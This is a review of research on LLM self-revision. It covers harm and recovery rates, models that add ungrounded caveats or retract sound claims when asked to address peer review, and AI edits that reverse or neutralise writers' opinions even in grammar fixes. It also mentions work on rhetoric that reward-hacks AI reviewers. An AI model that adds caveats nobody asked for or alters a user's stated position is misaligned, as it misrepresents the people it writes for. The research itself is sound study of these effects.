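The most detailed count of harm and recovery comes from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which covers one round of revision by 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Besides GSM8K, Zhang used BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, or nearly half of all model-test pairs.

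Three of Zhang's cases show how much the starting accuracy matters. The break-even values follow from the counts of changed answers.

| Percent | Right at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even | Right after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 19.1 | 35.0 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 1.4 | 20.7 | 93.6 | 87.6 |

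The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell 1.1. The larger model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, and it spoiled 159 and fixed 122. The formula predicts a loss here because the model started above its break-even accuracy. If its rates stayed the same, a second round would lower its accuracy by another 0.7 points, and it would eventually settle at about 86.5 percent.

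That loss is small, and Zhang's 95 percent interval for it runs from 0.1 to 2.1 points. The smaller Llama's gain is much too large to be chance, but it may overstate the benefit of revision. Its starting accuracy of 17 percent is suspiciously low, because Huang and colleagues got 62 percent from the older (though larger) Llama-2 on a sample of the same problems. Zhang also counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong, so some of the changes may come from formatting rather than better or worse reasoning.

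Olmo-3.1-32B fixed about a fifth of its errors, a much smaller share than Llama-3.1-70B did on the same test. Its accuracy still rose because it changed very few of its correct answers. When most of a draft is already correct, a reviser that rarely changes correct claims can improve it more than one that finds more of the errors.

Zhang also tested how the instruction affects these rates. Eleven models reconsidered the same first answers on BoolQ under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. On average, all five lowered accuracy. The neutral one, which told the model to double-check and to change its answer only if the passage contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. More forceful instructions to change produced more corrections but even more new errors. When Mara asks what is wrong with her draft, her question is closer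 to the forceful instructions.

### Revising only some of the answers

If a round fixes some answers and spoils others, the obvious remedy is to revise only those that need it. Zhang trained small programs to predict which answers needed revision, before the revision was available to them, from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer.

Using a program to pick which answers to revise worked well for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The model scored 80.8 percent if it kept all its first answers, 72.3 percent if it revised them all, and 86.0 percent if it revised only the ones the program picked. But on Corr2Cause, revising every answer would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1 to 83.7 percent. With the program it stayed at 56.1 percent, which shows that a cautious filter can block corrections as well as mistakes.

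For each model and test, Zhang then recorded a choice to keep every answer, revise every answer or revise selectively. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers. Zhang considers these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show in every case that the program had never seen the test questions. Building such a program also takes thousands of questions with known answers, which a columnist doesn't have.

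### Newer models

Zhang tested no commercial frontier models, and the models in the early experiments are now very old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tried one round of revision with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the five models combined, revision improved the results on every test.

Revision helped most where the model could easily check its answer. One test required finding true and false values that satisfied a logical formula, a task where answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on that test, on average. In a broader set of reasoning tasks, gains also tended to be larger where AI judges had rated the answers easier to verify. This fits the explanation for why *Self-Refine* and Huang and colleagues got such different results.

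On open-answer questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed about 0.5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones (the harm rate) and corrected about 9 percent of its wrong answers (the recovery rate), which gives a break-even accuracy of 95 percent. Its accuracy started at 81 percent and rose by 1.4 points. Another round of revision may therefore be fairly safe for a strong model, but it may not improve the answers much.

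A model's score can rise through revision even if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11 to 13.5 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance. It lost 77 percent of its right answers, but it had so few to begin with that correcting 12 percent of the wrong ones more than made up for the loss.

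The same model did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the decline may be specific to this model. Still, many clues are acceptable in Codenames, as many phrasings are in prose, and a reviser that always changes something will often replace a good choice.

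### Five rounds with and without guidance

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to real writing. Its 1,000 problems include law and humanities essays as well as mathematics, and each has a checklist of about ten points, all of which an answer must satisfy to pass. The researchers let 34 models write up to five versions of each answer. In one condition the models had to find the faults themselves, and in the other the researchers told them which points they had missed.

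| Percent of answers that pass | First version | Fifth version, no guidance | Fifth version, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

These models could make the right changes but mostly could not identify them on their own. When given feedback on only half of the checklist, they fixed those points and still struggled with the rest. The scores with guided feedback are inflated because the feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring, and no critic of Mara's column will have a list of everything a perfect version must contain. Still, the comparison suggests that the quality of the objections matters far more than the number of rounds.

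Feedback helps only if the model revising the answer can use it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models corrected their citations with a tool that tested whether each web link worked. GPT-5.1 ended with dead links in 0.6 percent of cases. The smaller GPT-5-nano, using the same tool, ended with 7.5 percent because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

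Later rounds can do harm even when the feedback is good. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents, which are models that write and run programs, feedback on each attempt at a long task. The agents met more of the new requirements with every attempt, but some got worse at preserving what the program already did. Between the second and third attempts, the pass rate on checks of this existing behavior rose from 95 to 100 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, but fell from 95 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85 to 80 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All these figures are multiples of five, so each drop may come from a single task.

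Models stronger than any of these were available by the end of 2026. They may well be better at finding their own mistakes, so the low unguided scores of these 2025 models may not apply to the ones people use now.

### Why the rates change between rounds

Yang and colleagues found that harm and recovery rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds, but other experiments have not found this. Lee and colleagues tracked individual checklist points as one model, DeepSeek-R1, revised its answers without guidance. The first revision failed about 6 percent of the points that the original answer had satisfied, and the second failed 43 percent of those that the first had satisfied. If the rates from the first revision had held, the second would have satisfied 43 percent of all points, but it satisfied 33 percent.

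The effect of repeated revision seems to depend on the form of the answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and let them revise their answers for up to five rounds. Unlike Yang and colleagues' models, these could see their earlier answers. With multiple choice, the models rarely changed an answer, whether it was right or wrong. With open-ended questions, they made many useful corrections in the first round or two, but harmful changes became more common in later rounds. Rahmani and colleagues think that open-ended answers gradually drift away from the question, and that a fixed set of options prevents this.

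Recovery rates can also fall because the easy errors are fixed first. Suppose ten answers are wrong, five because of slips that the model fixes 60 percent of the time in each round and five because of misunderstandings that it never fixes. The recovery rate is 30 percent in the first round, 17 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third, although the model has not changed.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that this also explains why GPT-3.5 corrected a larger share of its errors than a stronger DeepSeek model. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors, while DeepSeek corrected 20 percent and made no progress after the first round. Calculation mistakes made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting the problem up wrongly. If the same is true of people, a good writer leaves fewer errors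 for a critic to find but is less likely to fix them by looking again.

In most experiments, the first round brings most of the benefit. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) let two small Qwen3 models correct themselves up to three times. The larger model did best after two rounds, and the smaller was still improving after three. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rounds from two to five and found no steady trend in accuracy.

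Generating several separate answers may be a better use of extra effort than revising one answer for more rounds. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using nine GPT-3.5 responses per arithmetic problem. Three copies of the model debating for two rounds got 83.0 percent right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2 percent right. Bilal and colleagues refined eight separate attempts and then took a vote. Individual corrections were unreliable, but the vote cancelled out many of the bad ones. On one mathematics test, a very small model scored 58.0 percent with this method, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrefined attempts, though refining took much more computing.

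### When the reviser is a person with an argument

For a single round, the formula is only a count of outcomes, and it holds for anyone whose claims we can mark right or wrong. Predicting the result of many rounds requires further assumptions, which fit a model answering quiz questions much better than they fit Mara.

Mara remembers earlier rounds, so she can dismiss an objection she has already checked, but a long run of objections can wear her down. Her harm rate could fall as she learns or rise as she tires, so there is no reason to expect her accuracy to settle at the value her first round implies.

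The formula also treats each claim as a separate question, but the claims in an argument depend on one another. If Mara wrongly gives up the claim that happiness keeps rising with income, she may also have to drop any advice she based on it, so a single bad revision can remove several correct claims. Like any count of right and wrong answers, the formula doesn't measure hedging or changes in confidence.

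Mara can look things up, which gives her one advantage over a model working alone. Asking a model the same question again adds no evidence, but an objection can lead Mara to a study she had not read. She is therefore more like the guided models in *RefineBench*, though the feedback she gets may be less reliable than theirs, which was nearly always sound.

She can still apply the break-even test to the next round. If nine in ten of her claims are right, another round will make her more accurate only if its recovery rate is more than nine times its harm rate. She can't measure either rate without an answer key, so she would have to use rates from experiments in which people answer a question before and after hearing from an AI.

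## Research claims after three rounds of AI review and revision

Scoring answers as right or wrong is too coarse a measure for scientific prose. Liao and colleagues had 12 language models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers and tracked the 482 original claims through the revisions.

The papers first appeared online between March 2019 and November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The paragraphs average 128 words and come from passages where authors take a position, such as an analysis of results or a comparison with earlier work. Eight of the models are OpenAI GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra. The other four are Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

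In the basic task, a model received only one paragraph of the paper, a note on where it appeared, and a request to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review".

### How the study measures caution

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled every sentence in the originals and the revisions, with no information about who had written them. A sentence counted as an ungrounded qualification if it stated what the results do not show, raised a doubt that was not in the source, or limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Limitations that the authors had reported generally did not count. The main measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, so a 250-word paragraph with three of them scores 1.2.

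To check the labels, Liao and colleagues had a third model insert sentences of known types into the original paragraphs. The labeller identified 97 percent of the 308 inserted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the 133 inserted claims and genuine limitations.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also listed the claims in each original and classified each claim as kept, strengthened, softened, retracted or dropped in each revision. A revision denies a retracted claim but simply omits a dropped one. For example, a paper on ACML, a method for communication between software agents, said its results "imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6-astra's revision retracted this claim, saying that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

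### One request to revise

| | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened (%) | Claims retracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.4 |
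| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17 | 1.0 |

The older GPT versions added hardly any ungrounded qualifications. The rate rose clearly with GPT-5.5 and tripled with GPT-6-astra, mostly through sentences about what the results do not show. Softening increased more gradually from version to version, but retraction jumped with GPT-6-astra, which retracted at least one claim in about 40 percent of the paragraphs that analyse results. The other models almost never retracted anything.

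How AI revision changes a claim depends heavily on the model. It may also depend on reasoning effort, which was set high for GPT-5.1 and later versions but not for older ones.

A model that sees only one paragraph might raise doubts that the rest of the paper would settle. So Liao and colleagues also gave the models a sheet listing a paper's methods and all its reported results, and asked them to write the paragraphs from scratch, in a prompt that did not mention review. The differences between models shrank, but GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph, which a lack of results can't explain.

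### What sets it off

The wording of the request matters about as much as the choice of model. The next table shows how GPT-6-astra treated the same claims under six requests. These prompts also prohibited new results, numbers and citations, so the peer-review figures differ slightly from those above.

| Request | Claims softened (%) | Claims retracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9 | 0.2 |
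| Maximise the paper's chances of acceptance | 20 | 0.8 |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31 | 3.1 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33 | 6.0 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31 | 6.6 |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33 | 9.5 |

When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added more ungrounded qualifications than the originals contain, apart from tiny differences. This held even when the request mentioned a submission to a leading conference. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning a reviewer, led GPT-6-astra to add about 80 percent as many qualifications as it did for peer review. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 then added some.

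The request to maximise the chances of acceptance led to far fewer retractions than the request about a reviewer's concerns, though the stakes were the same. The model seems to respond more to the prospect of criticism than to the goal of getting published. Mara asks for criticism outright with "what is wrong with this?", so her results are likely to be nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

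Polishing can make claims too strong. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models paragraphs that already had suitable hedges and asked for something "more polished and compelling" for a top journal. All 45 revisions went beyond the evidence, for instance by removing hedges or adding words like "dramatically". Adding rules against this reduced the share to 60 to 63 percent. The word "compelling" probably caused much of the overstatement, since the plain polishing requests in the other study softened a few claims and added almost no doubts.

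Hedging has also declined in published papers. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use and found that words such as "may" and "suggest" were 22.8 percent less common in the later ones. This would make sense if most authors ask models to polish their writing and few ask for criticism, but a comparison over time can't rule out other changes in how the field writes.

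### Three rounds of review and revision

For the repeated rounds, Liao and colleagues had each of four models act as both critic and writer. Each model listed the paragraph's main weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. The next round started from the revised version. In a control chain, three of the models only polished the paragraph, also three times.

In the table below, a claim is intact if the revision states it at least as strongly as the authors did. The shares of intact claims come from subtracting the softened, retracted and dropped claims from the total, so they may be off by a percentage point.

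| Percent of original claims | Retracted, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Intact, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 50 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 41 | 28 | 27 |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3 | 21.4 | 17.4 | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 70 | 55 | 47 |
| GPT-6-astra, polish only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 94 | 91 | 93 |

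Retractions increase with each round only for Claude Opus 5.5, which makes almost none in the first. They peak in the second round for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and fall from the first round onwards for GPT-6-astra.

For GPT-6-astra, the share of retracted claims fell from 25 percent after the first round to 17 percent after the third, while the share of dropped claims rose from 8 to 30 percent. The fall in retractions doesn't mean that the claims were restored, because a revision that cuts the sentence denying a claim also cuts the last mention of it. The combined share of claims that were denied or missing rose from 33 to 47 percent.

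The other models also dropped more claims after three rounds (24 to 30 percent) than after one (7 to 9 percent). Liao and colleagues read 12 of the dropped claims to find out why. Disclaimers had replaced about a third. About half had disappeared because the critic asked for precision and the reviser turned the passage into definitions and statements of scope. Nobody had decided that those claims were wrong, but a reader of the new version would not know that the original had made them.

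Most of the change comes in the first round, so writers have the most to check after it. That round accounts for about four fifths of the drop in intact claims over three rounds for the three GPT versions, and a little over half for Claude Opus 5.5. In the quiz experiments, the first round also brought most of the benefit.

The paragraphs keep growing after the first round, and by the third they are more than twice their original length. GPT-6-astra's went from 128 words in the original to 248 after the first round and about 310 after the third, and GPT-5.6-sol's reached about 360. Between the first and third rounds, the density of ungrounded qualifications stayed roughly flat, moving from 1.87 to 1.67 per 100 words for GPT-6-astra and from 1.42 to 1.44 for GPT-5.6-sol. Because the paragraphs were longer, the number of these qualifications per paragraph still rose, from 4.6 to 5.2 for GPT-6-astra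 and from 3.3 to 5.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Density alone therefore doesn't show the hedging that the later rounds added.

After three rounds of polishing, about nine in ten claims were intact and the paragraphs were slightly shorter than the originals. Repeated rewriting alone therefore did not cause the changes seen after AI review and revision.

The instructions ruled out new experiments, results, analyses and citations, which probably makes the losses larger than necessary. If a criticism was that a comparison lacked a statistical test, the reviser could only explain, define terms or concede the point. It could not add the test, even if one appeared on the next page of the paper.

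### Whether the caution was warranted

Weakening or retracting a claim is the right response when the claim overstates the evidence. To find out how often claims did so, Liao and colleagues first used an AI judge, which compared each claim with the sheet of methods and results from the same paper. The judge rated only about 5 percent of the authors' claims as overstated or contradicted. It rated 30 percent of the claims that GPT-6-astra retracted when asked to address a reviewer's concerns as supported, so by this measure the model discarded many sound claims.

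However, two PhD students who labelled a sample of claims from the same sheets mostly agreed with the judge's "supported" labels, but both rejected all 12 of the "overstated" labels they checked. Two other PhD students then worked independently through 16 full papers and viewed the retractions much more favourably.

Two annotators looked at 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's revisions under the request about a reviewer's concerns. The automatic tracker had marked 46 of these as retracted, and the other 12 were included to hide which ones it had marked. The annotators agreed that 18 of the 58 were retractions. Both considered 13 of these retractions warranted and one unnecessary. They agreed that eight of the 18 retracted claims had been overstated or false and that eight were interpretations, meaning explanations that the results neither confirm nor refute. They did not agree that any of the 18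 was supported.

One of the warranted retractions concerns a paper on ALTI, a method for finding which words a model relied on. The paper had explained a good result by saying that the datasets were simpler. GPT-6-astra replied, in effect, that the comparison did not separate sentence length from other differences between the datasets. The full paper supports this objection, though someone reading only the paragraph might think the retraction needlessly cautious.

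The interpretations are harder to judge. A discussion section exists partly to offer explanations, including unproven ones. If the authors think theirs is likely, readers learn more from "probably because" than from a statement that no one has shown it. Softening a claim can therefore be better than retracting it, even where the original wording was too strong.

The same annotators judged the extra qualifications much less favorably than the retractions. They read 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, like Mara's remark that future studies could change the picture. The models' direct challenges to claims were usually worth considering, but most of the caveats they added were unnecessary.

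These numbers are small and come from single revisions. GPT-6-astra retracted more than twice as large a share of claims in the first review round, but nobody has checked those retractions against the full papers. Some may be less justified, because a reviser that retracts more claims has to include some that are less obviously overstated.

The retraction rates are also uncertain. The tracker found retractions in 46 of the 58 claims, but at least one annotator saw a retraction in only 28. If the tracker overcounted by the same factor in the review rounds, GPT-6-astra's rate would be between 10 and 15 percent, not 25. However, in a different sample, two other AI trackers each found 17 retractions and the main one found 11, and they often disagreed with it about which claims contained retractions. All of the trackers ranked GPT-6-astra first, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

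### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

Liao and colleagues next compared two revisions of each paragraph by the same model, one that polished it and one that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as conference reviewers and scored both versions. Four senior PhD students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 of the paragraphs. Each student saw only one version of any paragraph and did not know where the texts came from.

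| GPT-6-astra's revisions | Polished | Addressing a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers: overall quality (1–10) | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| AI reviewers: clarity (1–10) | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Human readers: ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Human readers: effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Human readers: authors' certainty (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |
| Human readers: comprehension questions right | 100% | 100% |

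The AI reviewers gave the more cautious version a higher score for clarity, but people found it harder to read. Readers could still answer every question about it, so the caveats had not hidden the information, though questions that everyone gets right can't detect smaller losses. The drop in perceived certainty may be appropriate if some of the original claims were overstated. But most of the qualifications the annotators checked were redundant, and redundant qualifications make claims seem less certain without giving readers a reason to doubt them.

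The cautious version may have scored higher because of other improvements. To test this, Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 remove the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions by four models and change nothing else. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average, with a drop of 0.41 where the cuts were smallest and 1.24 where they were largest. The soundness score fell by 1.12 on average. Cutting also made the texts 17 to 23 percent shorter, and AI reviewers may favour longer texts, so length could explain some of the drop. Replacing the removed qualifications with harmless sentences of equal length would have controlled for this.

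The reviewers' comments suggest why the caveats raise scores. When GPT-6-astra addressed a reviewer's concerns, complaints that its text claimed too much fell from 0.73 to 0.31 per review. Complaints about too much caution rose from 0.05 to 0.26, but they hardly affected the score. Reviewers who called a GPT revision too cautious still gave it between 6.5 and 6.8 on average, compared with 5.7 to 5.8 for the polished versions.

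A writer who uses such scores as a guide will tend to hedge more with each round. Suppose Mara adds a redundant caveat and her score goes up. In the next round she deletes it because the sentence is clumsy, but her score drops, so she puts it back. She gets no signal that the paragraph has become tiring to read, because her only critic doesn't penalize that. Human peer review, by contrast, barely changed the average amount of hedging.

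### Full papers give a different result

AI reviewers do not reward every kind of caution. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a hesitant one. They told it to keep the scientific content the same. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8, and the hesitant versions 13.6.

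All six AI reviewers favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of the papers and the hesitant version higher for 6 percent. It would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in their confident form and about 3 percent only in their hesitant form. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions and changed nothing else, the scores from all three reviewers they tested fell.

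*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in rewrites of 120 ICLR submissions. Making novelty claims more cautious lowered the overall score by 0.35 points on average, and framing the paper's scope more narrowly lowered it by 0.29. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had already found that AI judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, while human judges hardly reacted to it.

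Claude Sonnet 5 rewarded the qualified paragraphs in the study of defensive writing but marked down cautious claims of novelty when Li and colleagues used it as a reviewer, so the choice of reviewer doesn't explain the conflict. The type of caution may matter more. Phrases such as "appears to" and "would seem" make a whole paper sound unsure without answering any particular criticism, whereas a sentence about what a comparison fails to establish may answer an objection the reviewer was about to raise. The amount of text could matter too, because a reviewer with the full paper can look for the evidence behind a bold claim, but a reviewer with only one paragraph can't.

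No experiment has compared both types of caution in both settings. Until one does, the finding that AI review rewards hedging is best limited to single paragraphs and to qualifications that concede a specific point. This is close to what Mara does when she pastes in a passage and works through the objections.

A higher score after a critique is weak evidence that the critique helped. Li and colleagues compared second rewrites guided by an AI review with second rewrites done without one. The guided versions scored 0.04 points lower on average, so the review added nothing that another pass would not have. The gains from repeated rewriting shrank after the second pass.

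In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers raised their scores after AI-guided revision. But when the researchers compared 22 papers with their revised versions, the revisions had addressed only 81 of the 174 problems that rewording could have fixed. Most of the human-written papers whose scores were still low after six rounds were about risks or limitations. Human reviewers had given those papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted several of them.

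### What happens when nobody defends the claim

No author took part in any of the three-round chains. In each chain, the same model raised the objections, decided which ones deserved a response and made the changes, and no one involved believed the original claim or knew the reasons for it. The retraction and drop rates therefore apply to a writer who accepts every edit. A writer who sorts the objections before revising, or answers one by citing a result from elsewhere in the paper, could keep many of the claims that the models retracted or dropped.

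## Opinion essays rewritten with AI

An opinion essay has to match the view of the person who signs it. An AI revision can misrepresent that view by making the writer sound more or less certain than they are, even if it adds no false statements. Experiments have found both effects, and in some of them the writer's own view also changed.

### Neutral essays about money and happiness

In a user study, Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 American adults to write an essay on Mara's subject, "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly gave 55 participants access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked, while the other 45 wrote without AI. Of those with access, 27 used the model heavily and 28 said it had written less than 40 percent of their text, which the researchers checked against the transcripts. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't,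 or stayed neutral.

Neutral essays were 68.9 percent more common among the heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40 percent of the control essays had been neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

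These figures don't show that the AI made people neutral. The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The pre-task questionnaire covered AI and writing habits rather than money and happiness, so nobody can check whether the heavy users started out undecided.

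Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because the control group should contain about the same share of people who would have been heavy users. If the 28 light users were as neutral as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 percent. In groups this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The conversations included with two of the neutral essays show how hard it is to separate the writer's contribution from the model's. One writer asked for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once basic needs are met. The writer then asked for an introduction with nearly that thesis. The other writer asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then one that represented both fairly. Both writers asked for balance, though the first may have got the idea from the model.

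The model also told both writers that happiness levels off at about $75,000 a year, and both essays repeat it. Mara corrected the same claim in her first round. The essays sound balanced and well researched, but they contain an error that would not have appeared in a more opinionated essay without statistics.

The light users' essays resembled the control group's in content, and the light users felt their essays were just as much in their own voice. This suggests that consulting a model changes a text less than having the model write it, although the light users had also chosen to work this way. One of them asked how to make a draft clearer, revised it, asked whether it was ready and got more suggestions. Over the two rounds, "money is not needed for happiness" became "money is not strictly necessary for happiness". The hedge fits the essay, which goes on to argue that people worried about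 their bills have little room for happiness.

### People and models with the same feedback

The 86 essays on self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison, because the writers did not choose how much AI to use. Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022, *ArgRewrite V.2*) collected them from volunteers at two universities in Pittsburgh, most of them students. Everyone read the same article about the cars' advantages and disadvantages and wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper. They were told that good pieces keep "a clear position on the issue" and include a counter-argument. A few days later, each writer received an expert's comments and revised the draft.

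Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay. They measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They then plotted each draft as a point on a two-dimensional map that keeps the largest differences between drafts, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

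The arrows for people's own revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the map that contained no human essays. The models had therefore made the essays more alike.

But the arrows don't show what happened to the opinions, because an embedding also reflects vocabulary and tone, and the models changed both. In general revisions, for example, they cut the use of pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which makes an essay less personal without changing its conclusion. Swapping two words, however, can reverse an argument and hardly move the essay on the map. We have to read the essays to find out whether a position changed.

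One writer's draft began with a car crash that had injured some friends, weighed both sides, and ended up wary of self-driving cars. In revision, the writer added a clear thesis that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5-mini, asked for a general revision of the same draft, wrote "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though it kept the writer's refusal to buy such a car.

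Another writer was against the cars from the start. The conclusion changed as follows:

| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Writer's first draft | They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Writer's own revision | The same sentence |
| GPT-5-mini, grammar | For the near term, they are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" |
| GPT-5-mini, "minimal" edit | They "present serious trade-offs" |
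| GPT-5-mini, general revision | Their risks "outweigh the advantages" |

The original sentence was grammatical. "Likely" is arguably an improvement, since nobody can be certain how a new technology will turn out. But the writer had put no time limit on the claim, and a reader of the edited version could reasonably think the writer expects the cars to be worthwhile eventually. The "minimal" edit replaced the verdict with a neutral one, but its name is misleading because the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

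Claude Haiku did more damage in its grammar edit of another essay, where it reversed the comparison between "perks" and "cons". The student had concluded that perhaps America is not ready. The edit also deleted "perhaps" and added a condition, so that America is "not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently". This turned a doubt about whether to have the cars into a firm statement about when to have them. The conclusion also no longer fit the argument, because the edited essay says the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is a reason to go ahead.

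Ordinary proofreading may change essays less than these grammar edits suggest. The models usually received the expert's comments, which could concern the argument itself, along with the request to fix the grammar. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out, the measured shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. Most of the shift therefore came from including the comments. A writer who includes objections in the prompt may get a new argument even when asking only for grammar corrections.

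Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models steered the essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples, not on counting positions before and after, and the general revision in the table still firmly opposed the cars. The evidence that the models made essays more alike is much stronger than the evidence that they all favoured one side.

### Readers see stronger opinions

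Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a shift away from neutrality. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph.

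The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and most changes were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The AI versions also seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Röttger and colleagues compared two texts by the same person on the same proposal, so differences between people who like using AI and people who don't can't explain these results.

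Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves. The impressions were less accurate when AI had helped, which suggests that the AI wasn't just expressing strong feelings the writers had failed to get across.

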